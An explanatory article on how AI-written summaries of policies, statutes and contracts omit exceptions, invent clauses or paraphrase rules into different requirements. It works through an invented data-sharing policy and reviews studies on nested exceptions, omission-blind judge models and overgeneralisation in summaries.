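# Selective quotation and misquotation in AI summaries of governing rules

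## What a summary of rules must carry to the person who decides

Organisations rely on written rules such as statutes, company policies, contracts and technical standards. These texts are long, and people often have to apply them in a hurry. Many now ask a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns patterns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply, to summarise in a few lines what the rules require. The summary may leave out an exception, reword a rule so that it requires something else, or cite a clause that does not exist. It may also quote one clause word for word but leave out another that stops it from applying.

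Such errors have direct consequences when the reader is an AI agent, a model that can also take actions such as sending files. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Statute to Control Flow*, list tax assistants that compute penalties, privacy agents that process deletion requests and company bots that enforce access or reimbursement rules. An agent should not decide alone when the action is hard to undo or the rules reserve the decision for a person. It then reads the governing rules, meaning the policy, legal or contractual provisions that decide the case, and writes a short note for a reviewer, the person who decides. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, describe such an arrangement in a UK immigration pilot, where a system from their company, Aethis, prepares eligibility evaluations and solicitors make the decisions.

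The reviewer may read nothing except the note. Reading the rules in full can take a lot of work. Privacy policies, for example, mix legal and technical terms with conditional phrasing, and users must go through several interconnected documents to work out where their data goes (Dewri, 2025, *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*). Reviewers without time for that depend on the note, so they can't consider a clause that the agent leaves out.

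### The data-sharing case

Take a company with a Data Sharing Policy and a separate Security Standard. Three provisions (a provision is one numbered unit of a rule text, such as a clause or section) bear on the case:

- Data Sharing Policy 4.1: "Staff may share customer records with an approved vendor."
- Data Sharing Policy 4.2: "Clause 4.1 does not apply to health records, unless the customer has consented in writing."
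- Security Standard 7.3: "No customer record may be stored outside the region without the security officer's approval."

Someone asks an agent to send a batch of customer records, including some health records, to an approved vendor that stores its data outside the region. The agent finds no written consent from the customers whose health records are in the batch, and no approval from the security officer. It refers the case to a manager.

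The right answer is "not yet". Clause 4.1 gives permission because the vendor is on the approved list, but clause 4.2 withdraws it for the health records unless the customer consents in writing. Standard 7.3 requires the security officer's approval for every record in the batch, and neither a customer's consent nor the vendor's place on the list can replace it. So the ordinary records still need that approval, and the health records also need written consent from each customer concerned.

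As a test for a single record, the three provisions come to this:

V and (C or not H) and (S or not O)

Here V means the vendor is on the approved list, H means the record is a health record, C means the customer has consented in writing, O means the vendor will store the record outside the region, and S means the security officer has approved the storage. The transfer is allowed only if all three parts of the test hold. The test assumes that staff may share only what the policy permits. Clause 4.2 removes a permission without itself forbidding anything, but under this assumption a transfer without permission is not allowed.

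### How rule texts are built

Drafters usually put the main message first. *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), from the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, which drafts bills for the US House of Representatives, has a template that opens with the general rule. Next come exceptions for the persons or things the rule doesn't cover, then special rules for those it covers differently. Definitions and effective dates come near the end. The Scottish Government's *Drafting Matters!* likewise advises drafters to give the main proposition prominence and to state exceptions and qualifications separately. This order suits someone who reads the whole text, but it also means that the easiest sentence to quote on its own is often the one with the fewest limits.

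Some limits are in the general rule itself, such as the condition "approved" in clause 4.1. The verb also matters because, as the House Office of the Legislative Counsel explains, "shall" makes an action compulsory, "may" permits it and "may not" forbids it. Clause 4.1 uses "may", so it allows staff to share records but doesn't require them to, and nothing in the clause stops the manager from refusing even when every condition is met.

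Chen and colleagues use the term *defeater* for any words that narrow, override or block another rule. An exception is a defeater that blocks a general rule, and a counter-exception is a defeater that blocks another defeater. Clause 4.2 contains both. Its first half is an exception for health records, and "unless the customer has consented in writing" is a counter-exception. Simpson and colleagues write the pattern as "A is required UNLESS B applies, UNLESS C overrides B". Each layer reverses the answer. Leaving the storage question aside, staff may share an ordinary record, may not share a health record, and may share a health record if the customer has consented in writing. A summary that stops one layer early gives the wrong answer for the cases that the next layer covers. Chen and colleagues call this failure silent scope omission when nothing in the output reveals it.

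Real rules on health data are structured the same way. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, starts by prohibiting the processing of such data. It then lifts the prohibition where the person has given explicit consent, unless EU or national law does not allow the person to lift it.

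One of these layers can depend on just a few words. If clause 4.2 lost "in writing", a spoken yes would be enough. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004) concerned five words. Before 1994, the US Bankruptcy Code let a court award reasonable compensation to a list of people that ended with "or to the debtor's attorney". Congress deleted that phrase, leaving a gap in the grammar that looked like a drafting error. The Court applied the text as it stood. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's case note *Chapter 7 Debtors’ Attorneys Must Be Employed Pursuant to §327*, the debtor's attorney could from then on receive compensation for work after the filing only if the trustee had appointed the attorney with the court's approval, whether or not Congress had intended that. Congress removed those words itself, but a careless summary of the older text could have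 dropped the same five and led an attorney with a good claim to believe he had none.

A rule's limit may also be in a definition, some way from the rule itself. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting guidance* (2024), which the drafters of UK government bills use, separates definitions that replace a term's ordinary meaning from those that only clarify, widen or narrow it. The office's *Legislative drafting a fictional example* contains a made-up clause about carbonated pineapple soft drinks. A regulator may fine people up to £2,000 for breaking the clause, and only the definition at the end limits it to drinks with an alcoholic strength of 1.2% or less. The maker of a stronger drink who saw only the duty and the penalty would think that they applied. In the data-sharing case, a real policy would need to define "approved vendor", "customer record" and "region", and an agent that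 took these terms in their everyday sense could mislead the manager without misquoting a word.

Provisions depend on one another even where no words link them. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel tells its drafters, "A legislative proposition must be read in context", and adds that they need no cross-reference where the connection is clear. In one of its examples, a set of rules on permits to play music, the fourth subsection is simply "A permit must be in the prescribed form", and a reader has to go back to the first to learn what the permit is for. Explicit links can also tell the reader little. The office points out that "This section is subject to section x" does not show whether section x adds conditions, lays down different rules for a particular case or makes exceptions. If an agent copies such a phrase into its note, the reviewer learns that a limit exists but not what it is.

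Sometimes two provisions conflict and a further rule settles which one prevails. *Order of Precedence-Uniform Contract Format* (1997), a standard clause in the US government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), ranks the parts of a contract in five steps, from the schedule at the top to the specifications at the bottom. A contractor who saw only a quotation from the specifications might be relying on text that another part of the contract overrides. The data-sharing case doesn't need a ranking because staff can obey both documents by getting the security officer's approval first. But neither clause 4.1 nor clause 4.2 mentions Standard 7.3, so the agent has to find it in another document and tell the manager about it.

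### Faithfulness and completeness

A summary is faithful when the source supports everything in it, and complete when it includes everything in the source that could change the decision. A summary can have either property without the other, so checking for one does not establish the other.

The usual tests of faithfulness check only the sentences already in the summary. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a paper on human judgments of faithfulness, includes a prompt that gives a model one summary sentence at a time. The model must count the sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it, and must fail it when in doubt. A full copy of clause 4.1 would pass this strict test every time, even if the summary left out clause 4.2, because the model would have no sentence to grade for the missing clause.

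Some checkers ignore omissions on purpose. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), on AI-written clinical notes, prints the instructions its authors used in production for a faithfulness judge, a model that grades another model's output. The judge must not flag information that appears in the transcript but not in the note, presumably because every summary leaves things out and a judge that flagged each omission would reject them all. An alternative version in the same paper tells the judge to flag only omissions that matter clinically, such as a diagnosis, medication or allergy that is material to the patient's care.

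Completeness therefore needs a standard for what matters. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) defines a summary as incomplete if it lacks a decision, qualification, number or condition that a reader needs to get the source's meaning. A reviewer can narrow this standard to what matters in the case at hand. The agent may leave out a clause on paper archives if the batch has no paper in it. It may leave out clause 4.2 for a batch without health records, but must include it for this batch, which has them. The same note can thus be complete for one batch and incomplete for another, and nobody can tell which from the note alone. Dewri, who also treats accuracy and completeness as separate problems, observes that omissions are often subtle because an answer full of directly relevant details can look complete.

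The law of securities fraud has had to deal with true statements that mislead. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company's failure to disclose something cannot support a private action under one US anti-fraud rule unless it makes a statement misleading. The rule does cover half-truths. Baker and Dikkers (2024), in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*, quote the Court's description of a half-truth as a statement that is true "only so far as it goes" and leaves out critical facts that would qualify it. A note to a reviewer is rarely equivalent to silence, because a manager who receives it takes it as the answer to which rules apply. Without a note, the manager would know that somebody still has to open the policy. A note that omits a provision bearing on the case is therefore a half-truth.

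### Four faulty notes

A sound note to the manager would give all three provisions and say that the agent found the vendor on the approved list but found no written consent and no approval from the security officer. Each note in the table has only one fault.

| Fault | What the manager reads about the rules | What the manager wrongly decides |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 4.2 is missing | Clause 4.1 and Standard 7.3, both accurate | To get the security officer's approval and then send the whole batch, health records included, without the customers' consent |
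| The word "approved" is missing | "Staff may share customer records with a vendor", then clause 4.2 and Standard 7.3, both accurate | That any vendor will do, so that the same transfer could go to one that nobody has approved |
| Clause 4.4 does not exist | The three real provisions, then "4.4: A manager may waive the consent that clause 4.2 requires" | To waive consent and send the health records as soon as the security officer approves |
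| Standard 7.3 is missing | Clause 4.1, quoted exactly, and clause 4.2, accurate | To send the ordinary records abroad at once, and the health records as soon as the customers consent |

The note without clause 4.2 is faithful throughout. The test for a single record is missing only the part "C or not H". The manager even takes the careful step of calling the security officer, and may feel more confident as a result.

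The note with "a vendor" is harder to classify. It is true on a narrow reading, since an approved vendor is a vendor, and a lenient checker might accept it, but the manager will take it to mean any vendor. This does no harm while the records go to the vendor in the request. It becomes harmful if that vendor turns out to be too slow or expensive and the agent proposes another, because the manager no longer knows there is a list to check.

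The note with the invented clause 4.4 includes every real provision, but the manager who reads it still decides wrongly. The false clause seems to let the manager bypass clause 4.2 on their own authority, so they have no reason to ask anyone else for permission.

If the manager checked the last note against the Data Sharing Policy, they would find clause 4.1 quoted exactly and clause 4.2 described accurately. But the context that completes the quotation is in the Security Standard, which nothing in the note would lead the manager to open.

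## Missing exceptions and conditions

An agent can leave clause 4.2 out of its note even when its prompt contains the whole Data Sharing Policy. This silent scope omission is hard to notice because most requests don't trigger the exception. If nine batches in ten contain only ordinary records, the missing clause affects at most one decision in ten. A company that tests the agent on a few everyday requests may never see it fail.

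Chen and colleagues argue that many legal benchmarks are weak because they mark only the final answer. A model that ignores an exception can still get full credit if the general rule happens to give the right result. The researchers therefore built NormBench, which tests whether a model can work out which clause overrides which. Its 2,290 items cover 1,790 distinct provisions. Of these provisions, 1,524 are Chinese, mostly from national laws, and 266 are English, from US tax law, the GDPR and corporate policies. The other 500 items are official English translations of Chinese provisions already in the set.

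### How a rule becomes a tree

For each provision, the model must produce a *span-grounded deontic tree*. "Deontic" refers to what people must, may or must not do, and "span-grounded" means that each part of the tree points to exact words in the provision. The tree has one or more branches, and each branch has four parts:

- The anchor is the phrase that locates the rule in the text, such as "may share".
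- The modality is the type of rule, such as a permission, an obligation or a prohibition.
- The condition tree joins the rule's conditions with "and" and "or". Each condition has a label, such as subject, time limit or threshold.
- The effects are the words for what follows if the conditions hold.

An exception adds a further element, the exclusion guard. A rule text usually gives an exception once, but the tree records it twice, in the general rule's branch and in a branch of its own. If R stands for the general rule's own conditions and T for the exception's trigger, the branches are:

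General branch: R and not T

Exception branch: R and T

The exclusion guard, "not T", means the general branch holds only if the exception's trigger, T, is false. No case can satisfy both branches, so a program running the rule gets the same result whichever branch it checks first.

Clauses 4.1 and 4.2, taken together as one text, need three branches because the counter-exception for written consent repeats the procedure one level down.

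| Branch | Anchor | Modality | Conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | "may share" | Permission | Approved vendor, and not a health record | Staff may share the record |
| Exception | "does not apply" | Other | Approved vendor, health record, and no written consent | Clause 4.1 gives no permission |
| Counter-exception | "may share" | Permission | Approved vendor, health record, and written consent | Staff may share the record |

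The exception's modality is "other" because clause 4.2 withdraws a permission without forbidding anything. In the letters of the earlier test for a single record (V for an approved vendor, H for a health record, C for written consent), the three sets of conditions are:

V and not H

V and H and not C

V and H and C

The general rule and the counter-exception both permit sharing. Joining their conditions with "or" gives V and (C or not H), which is the earlier test without its last part. NormBench doesn't cover that part because it comes from Standard 7.3, in another document, and NormBench covers only limits within a single provision.

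Chen and colleagues measure the depth of a rule by its longest chain of defeaters. The exception for health records defeats the general permission, and written consent defeats that exception, so these clauses have a depth of two. Clause 4.1 alone has a depth of zero. If clause 4.2 ended at "health records", the depth would be one.

The guard makes some omissions easy to detect. If a model writes the exception branch but omits the guard on the general rule, a health record without consent satisfies both branches, and a program can report the clash. Chen and colleagues present this as protection against silent omission, since a missing trigger becomes a structural error. But a tree that contains clause 4.1 and omits clause 4.2 entirely has no internal clash, so a program could reject it only by comparing it with a separate list of the exceptions in the text.

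Exceptions can also overlap. Suppose the policy had another exception for children's records, and the batch included a child's health record. If both exceptions lead to the same result, the annotators join their triggers with "or". If the text gives a different result when both apply, they add a branch for it. They rank one exception above the other only where the text does so, for example with "notwithstanding", and otherwise mark the provision as ambiguous. An agent could likewise tell the manager in its note that the policy doesn't rank the exceptions.

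### How scores fall with depth

Chen and colleagues tested whether models connect the parts of a rule correctly by scoring the links in each tree, such as the link between an exception and the rule it limits. The score combines the share of the model's links that are correct with the share of the correct links that the model found, and a perfect tree scores 1.

| Model | No exception | Depth one | Depth two or more |
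|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The data-sharing clauses belong in the last column. Chen and colleagues describe performance as fairly stable up to one exception, then dropping sharply once exceptions are nested. This is true of GPT-5.2, but the other two models lose more when the first exception appears (0.07 and 0.08) than when nesting begins (0.04 and 0.06). Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to nesting rather than text length, because it persisted when they controlled for length.

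The measure is strict, and a model can lose credit by marking a phrase slightly too long or too short, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5.2 would decide 93% of nested cases wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.25 on links but 0.64 on a measure that gives partial credit for similar trees. People find the task hard too. Annotators with legal training produced matching tree structures only 70.8% of the time before they discussed their differences.

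A more direct measure of omission is the share of exception triggers that a model recovered from passages known to contain at least one. Gemini 3 Pro recovered 55%, GPT-5.2 57% and Claude Opus 4.5 64%. Each model missed at least a third of the triggers, although some of the losses may come from failed output, since these models returned a tree for only 77% to 84% of the items. Specialised legal models did worse, and two, ChatLaw and LawGPT, recovered less than 8%. These systems all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

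Chen and colleagues use the term *Auditability Trap* for output that looks well sourced but has the wrong logic. The source supported 77% of the passages Gemini 3 Pro cited and 79% of those GPT-5.2 cited, yet both models linked the passages badly. In the data-sharing case, a model might find all the right phrases but attach the written consent condition to clause 4.1. Its note would read: "Staff may share customer records with an approved vendor if the customer has consented in writing. This does not apply to health records." A manager who looked up each phrase would find it in the policy, but would ask for consent that ordinary records don't need and refuse to send health records even when the customers had agreed.

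Translation can also change the structure. When Chen and colleagues gave models the same provisions in Chinese and in official English translation, the resulting trees often differed. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average match, at 0.38 out of 1. So two offices that read the same company policy in different languages could receive notes that list different exceptions.

### When a tree helps a model decide

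To test whether trees might still be useful as an aid, the researchers added one to the statute text in two sets of legal questions, LegalBench (English) and LexEval (Chinese). On LegalBench, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 37.8% to 42.0% correct, while GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, fell from 45.7% to 41.1%. On LexEval, DeepSeek-V3.2's score stayed the same and GPT-4o-mini's rose by about one point.

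An exception in the statute doesn't always matter to the facts of the question. On LegalBench questions where the outcome did depend on an exception, the tree raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 6.3 points, compared with half a point on all questions whose statute contained an exception. GPT-4o-mini still did worse with the tree, but it lost 4.2 points instead of 10.2.

This supports the narrow claim that a tree can help when the facts trigger an exception and may distract the model when they don't, but the evidence is thin. Only one of the two models improved, and it still got about two-thirds of those questions wrong. A model that used the trees also classified which questions depended on an exception, which may have favoured the method. Chen and colleagues warn that systems should validate automatically generated trees, and repair or reject faulty ones, before acting on them.

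### Omissions in answers and summaries

Reviewers normally receive prose answers, and the wording of the request can affect whether those answers mention an exception. Dewri gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the full privacy policy of IEEE, a professional association for engineers, and asked whether IEEE would comply with a request to erase personal data under the GDPR. The reply opened with "Yes" and explained how to send the request. It did not mention that the right to erasure has exceptions, for instance where IEEE needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. When Dewri added "Provide a comprehensive answer", GPT-4o included a paragraph on the exceptions.

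GPT-4o left out the exceptions in Article 17 of the GDPR. IEEE's policy, the text in its prompt, does not list them. GPT-4o could supply them, but did so only when the user asked for a fuller answer, and someone who doesn't know that exceptions exist has little reason to ask.

In a question closer to the data-sharing case, Dewri asked GPT-4o what information IEEE may share with third parties. It described the purposes of sharing but left out specifics in the policy, such as credit card data and conference registration details. When told to read each paragraph carefully and list the items, it included more of them, but still not all. It made different errors on two other questions. It said users could opt out of data collection by unsubscribing, although the policy offers no such choice, and it gave general reasons for collecting some data where the policy gives none. These are single examples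 from one model, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

For *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) built a browser extension that uses GPT-4o to assess privacy policies and answer questions about them, and 22 people tried it. The researchers found problems in 60 of the 368 chat replies (16.3%). In 12 replies, about 3% of the total, the model ignored or omitted relevant information unless the user explicitly asked for it.

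That 3% does not measure how often exceptions are dropped. In the one omission that Freiberger and colleagues print, a user asks how the policy communicates something, and the reply only refers to "the relevant sections". The 12 cases also exclude 13 replies that were incomplete because the extension had captured only part of a policy. In one of these, the model replied that there were "no clear details about the security measures". The cause matters to the developer, who must fix either the model's instructions or the software that collects the text. The effect on a reviewer is the same, and a statement that the policy has no such rule may be worse than leaving the rule out, because it discourages the reviewer from looking for it.

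Instructions to be brief may contribute to these omissions. One of the extension's two chat prompts told the model "Keep it short!" at the beginning and again near the end. Dewri suggests that a model told to be brief favours commonly relevant details over unusual cases. A clause on health records is an unusual case in a policy that mostly covers ordinary ones.

Longer documents make selection harder because a summariser has to find a small amount of important material in a large amount of text. Elaraby and Litman (2026), in *ARC*, tested summaries of 1,049 legal opinions averaging 4,382 words. Sentences that set out the issues, the court's reasons or its conclusions made up only 7.7% of the opinions but 66.5% of the human-written summaries.

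To measure coverage, Elaraby and Litman used one model to break each important argument into single facts and another to label each fact as present, missing or wrong in the summary. An argument's score is the share of its facts that the summary covers, and the summary's score is the average of the argument scores. In one example, a summary covers one of three facts about the issue, one of three about the reasons and all the facts about the conclusion, so its score is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1) / 3, or about 0.56.

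The best of the eight models scored 0.725 across the full set, compared with 0.982 for the human summaries. Depending on the model, the models' summaries omitted 28% to 47% of the important facts and misstated only 3% to 6%. A check for false statements would have caught only a small part of what was wrong with them.

The models also drew mostly on the beginning and end of an opinion, and coverage was lower when the important arguments came later on average. But the correlations were weak, between -0.14 and -0.21, so average position accounts for less than 5% of the variation in scores. On a smaller set of scientific articles, Elaraby and Litman found no consistent effect of position.

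Summaries of rule texts may have a similar problem, since exceptions are often in the middle of the text. This is an inference from a study of court opinions, which are structured differently. The models were also small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and the prompt didn't tell them what was important. A larger model with instructions to include every exception should omit less, but the study doesn't show how much less.

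### Why judge models overlook what is missing

A judge model that checks a summary sentence by sentence has nothing to test when a clause is missing. It could instead compare the whole summary with the whole source to find gaps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the August 2026 study of clinical notes, tested this approach.

The notes came from consultations between doctors and patients. The researchers needed complete notes so that they could remove one fact and know exactly what was missing. All 98 existing clinician notes that they audited had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript, so they used models to list the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and created faulty versions. The main test had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with added or altered content, and 112 complete notes for comparison.

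The researchers built eight simple judges that differed in whether they checked only for faithfulness or also for completeness, gave a verdict or a score, and ran once or eight times. Each judge rated a faulty note and its complete version, and the researchers counted how often the faulty one was rated lower, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.50. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

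In practice, a judge must assess a single note without a complete version to compare it with. The table shows results for several methods on this task.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the instruction that omissions are not errors | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Same judge without that instruction | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Same judge with an instruction to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
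| Yes/no judge for faithfulness and completeness, run eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Checklist of about 25 items, generated for each consultation | 67.7% | 50.9% |
| Separate fact list, with a flag for any missing critical fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists facts and then checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first three rows use three wordings of the same prompt. Deleting the line that told the judge to ignore omissions did not help. Directly instructing the judge to report omissions helped, but it still missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes and flagged about one in eight complete notes.

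False alarms matter because omissions may be rare. If ten of 100 notes have an omission, then at the rates in the table the yes/no judge would flag about four of those ten and 29 of the 90 complete notes. Someone would have to reread 33 notes to find four faults. The method with a separate fact list would find two or three of the ten, but it would raise only about two false alarms.

According to the study, asking "Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. The judge can compare a false statement in the note with the source, but an omission leaves no text in the note to compare. AbsenceBench, an earlier benchmark, found the same weakness when models had both the original and the shortened document. Placeholders at the gaps recovered much of the lost performance, but a checker would need to know where the gaps are to insert them.

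The two methods at the bottom of the table look for gaps by checking whether each expected fact is present. In the method with a separate list, a model extracts facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another step removes weak items and grades how serious each remaining fact is. A judge then decides whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent. In the single-prompt method, one model does both the listing and the checking, with extra room to reason. This catches more faulty notes at about a tenth of the cost, but it returns only a score, while the separate list shows the reviewer which fact is missing.

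Giving a judge a list of facts isn't enough. On a smaller set of notes, a judge that gave one overall score reached 0.57 in the paired comparison, and 0.63 with a fact list in its prompt. A method that used a similar list but required a separate verdict for each fact reached 0.79. Averaging those verdicts can erase the benefit, because one missing fact in a list of about 38 barely changes the average. Average coverage was 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

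Even the better methods missed most omissions, especially when the note repeated the removed fact elsewhere. The single prompt flagged 4 of 57 such notes, and the rule based on critical facts flagged none. The data-sharing equivalent would be a note that leaves out clause 4.2 but ends with "No written consent from the health-record customers". A checker may count consent as covered, while the manager can't tell whether the missing consent blocks the transfer.

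The weak results for simple judges also depend on the model and its settings. The main tests used one family of models with no extra reasoning. More reasoning raised the plain judge's score in the paired comparison from 0.57 to 0.67. With one of the simple prompts, a judge from Google's Gemini family, which could not run without reasoning, flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of complete ones. The authors also have a commercial interest, since they run one of the tested judges in production and the lead author works at the company Composo.

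### From clinical notes to rules

The percentages apply to clinical notes and could be quite different for summaries of rules. The difficulty should remain, because a judge comparing a policy with a note also has nothing to point to when a clause is missing.

Rules have an advantage here. Their numbered provisions already supply much of the list that a model had to extract from a conversation. A checker can go through the Data Sharing Policy clause by clause and ask whether the note covers each one. It should divide clauses with several layers, however. "Does the note cover clause 4.2?" might get a yes for a note that mentions health records but leaves out consent. The clauses need at least these three questions:

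- Does the note limit sharing to approved vendors?
- Does it exclude health records from the general permission?
- Does it state that written consent restores the permission?

Deciding which omissions matter is harder here than in the clinical study, which graded each fact before looking at the note. The importance of clause 4.2 depends on the batch, so the checker needs the facts of the case as well as the policy. Otherwise it will either flag every omitted clause or miss the one that decides the outcome.

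### Checklists and word searches

A fixed checklist saves writing new questions for each document. GAVEL-REF, a method for grading summaries of legal cases, uses one with 26 items. Such a list works best when the documents contain the same kinds of information. Company policies vary more, and a fixed list can't include conditions its designers didn't foresee. A general item such as "states the exceptions" doesn't solve this, because a note could pass by giving only one of two exceptions.

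A checklist written for a particular document can be more specific, but its length and content affect the result. In the clinical study, the checklist of about 25 items flagged half of the complete notes. A cruder method with about 62 facts per consultation flagged nearly all of them, because even a good note leaves out minor details. With a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms at or below 10%, the shorter checklist caught 16% of notes with omissions and the longer list caught 21%.

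A plain text search of the source takes much less computing than a check by a model. A program finds every "unless", "except", "subject to" and "provided that", and someone checks whether the summary includes the limit attached to each one. Unlike a model, the program gives the same result every time.

The search misses many limits because they use other words. In the Data Sharing Policy, it finds "unless" in clause 4.2, and a person who then reads the full sentence will see both the exception for health records and the counter-exception for consent. But it misses "approved" in clause 4.1, and it would find nothing in clause 4.2 if the sentence stopped at "does not apply to health records". It would also miss Standard 7.3, even if someone searched that document too, because the limit there begins with "without". Adding "without", "only" and "does not apply" to the search would catch more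 limits but also return more irrelevant matches. Definitions often contain none of these words.

A keyword match also doesn't show whether the exception matters. Chen and colleagues call keywords a noisy signal because a statute can contain an exception that has nothing to do with the facts. A match doesn't show which rule the exception limits either, and the models in NormBench did badly at identifying this. NormBench can't show how often a keyword search would miss a limit, because it favoured provisions with explicit cue words when selecting the Chinese texts and required explicit exception language in the English ones.

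The two methods work better together. A checker can start with the numbered provisions, use the search to find places that need closer reading, and turn each limit into a question about the note. This can still miss a note that mentions every limit but connects them wrongly. To test for that, the checker can make up one record for each of the tree's three branches. A person or model who has only the note should reach the same answer as the tree for all three records. The note that attached consent to clause 4.1 fails on two of them, because it requires consent for the ordinary record and forbids the transfer of the health record with consent. Chen and colleagues did not test trees in this way, so it is unknown how well a model would carry out this check.

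## Paraphrases that change what a rule requires

An agent's note can cover all three provisions in the data-sharing case and still mislead the manager if it paraphrases one of them in a way that changes what it requires. *Paraphrase drift* is any change in what a rule requires that comes from restating it, once or repeatedly. Unlike a missing clause, it leaves a sentence that a checker can compare with the source. But the paraphrase usually looks much like the original, and a manager who sees only the note has no reason to doubt it.

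### Small changes that reverse a decision

The first two rows of the table use clause 4.1. The other rows are invented examples for the same company.

| Change | Source | Paraphrase | What the manager wrongly decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | "Staff may share customer records with an approved vendor" | "Staff must share customer records with an approved vendor" | To send the batch despite doubts about the vendor, because refusing seems to break the policy |
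| Dropped adjective | "an approved vendor" | "a vendor" | To use a vendor that is not on the list |
| Defined term replaced | "health records", which the policy defines to include orders for medicine | "medical files" | To send a list of pharmacy orders without the customers' consent |
| "Or" for "and" | "written consent and the security officer's approval" | "written consent or the security officer's approval" | To send health records abroad with only one of the two |
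| Threshold | "A batch of 500 records or more needs a director's signature" | "A batch of more than 500 records needs a director's signature" | To send a batch of exactly 500 without a signature |
| Time limit | "An approval lapses 30 days after the request" | "An approval lapses after 30 days" | To count from the day of the approval and rely on one that has lapsed |
| One case made general | "The security officer approved storage abroad for the March batch" | "The security officer has approved storage abroad" | To send the April batch without asking again |

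Getting a modal verb wrong can make a rule stricter or weaker. Replacing "may" with "must" takes away a choice, and Dewri also remarks on this kind of strengthening. A weaker verb can make a ban sound like advice, as in "Customer records should stay in the region unless the security officer approves".

Dropping an adjective or using a broader noun makes a rule cover more. *LGMT* (2026), a paper on testing how reliably models reason, shows how a broader noun affects a simple inference. "My car has four wheels" implies "I own a car", but "My vehicle has four wheels" does not. When "vehicle" replaced "car", the model correctly changed its answer from "Yes" to "Unknown".

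A broader word makes a permission looser, as "a vendor" does in clause 4.1, but makes a prohibition stricter. If a summary paraphrased Standard 7.3 as "No record may be stored outside the region without the security officer's approval", the manager might hold back a supplier list that the standard does not cover.

"And" and "or" are easy to confuse when an agent turns an exception into a positive rule. Clause 4.2 withdraws the permission for health records without written consent (H and not C), so the permission survives in these cases:

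not (H and not C) = (not H) or C

The "and" has to become "or". An agent that keeps the "and" would write, "Staff may share a record if it is not a health record and the customer has consented in writing." This misstates the rule for both health records and other records, as did the note that attached consent to clause 4.1.

*Text2NGAC* (2026), a paper on turning written access rules into a form that software can enforce, gives a rough idea of how often one rewording changes a rule. DeepSeek-Chat paraphrased 40 sentences from each of three sets of rules, with instructions to preserve every actor, action and resource, and whether each rule allowed or forbade something. A second model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, checked the 120 paraphrases for changes in meaning and discarded 10, or about 8%. The checker may have missed some changes and rejected some accurate paraphrases. An agent writing a note would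 also rarely have such precise instructions about what to keep.

### Broader conclusions in summaries of research

A much larger study measured a similar kind of broadening in summaries of scientific texts. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. They collected 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles, and looked for three changes:

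- a finding about a limited group becomes a claim about a whole category
- a past result becomes a statement in the present tense
- a description becomes a recommendation

One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the dose, the period and the comparison. A similar summary of a rule would leave out the rule's threshold and time limit.

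Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean that models overgeneralised five times as often. For example, if 20% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, about 55% of the models' summaries would have one.

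Most models drew broad conclusions more often when asked to be accurate. Across the abstract summaries, a prompt with the instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a simple request. The table shows four models' results on 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had broad conclusions.

| Model | Broad conclusions after a simple request | Broad conclusions after a request for accuracy |
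|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have had an effect like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

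These figures can't be used as error rates for summaries of rules. Rules are already in the present tense and tell people what to do, so two of the three changes hardly apply to them. The third, turning a limited or quantified statement into a claim about a whole category, does apply, and it was the most frequent change in the study.

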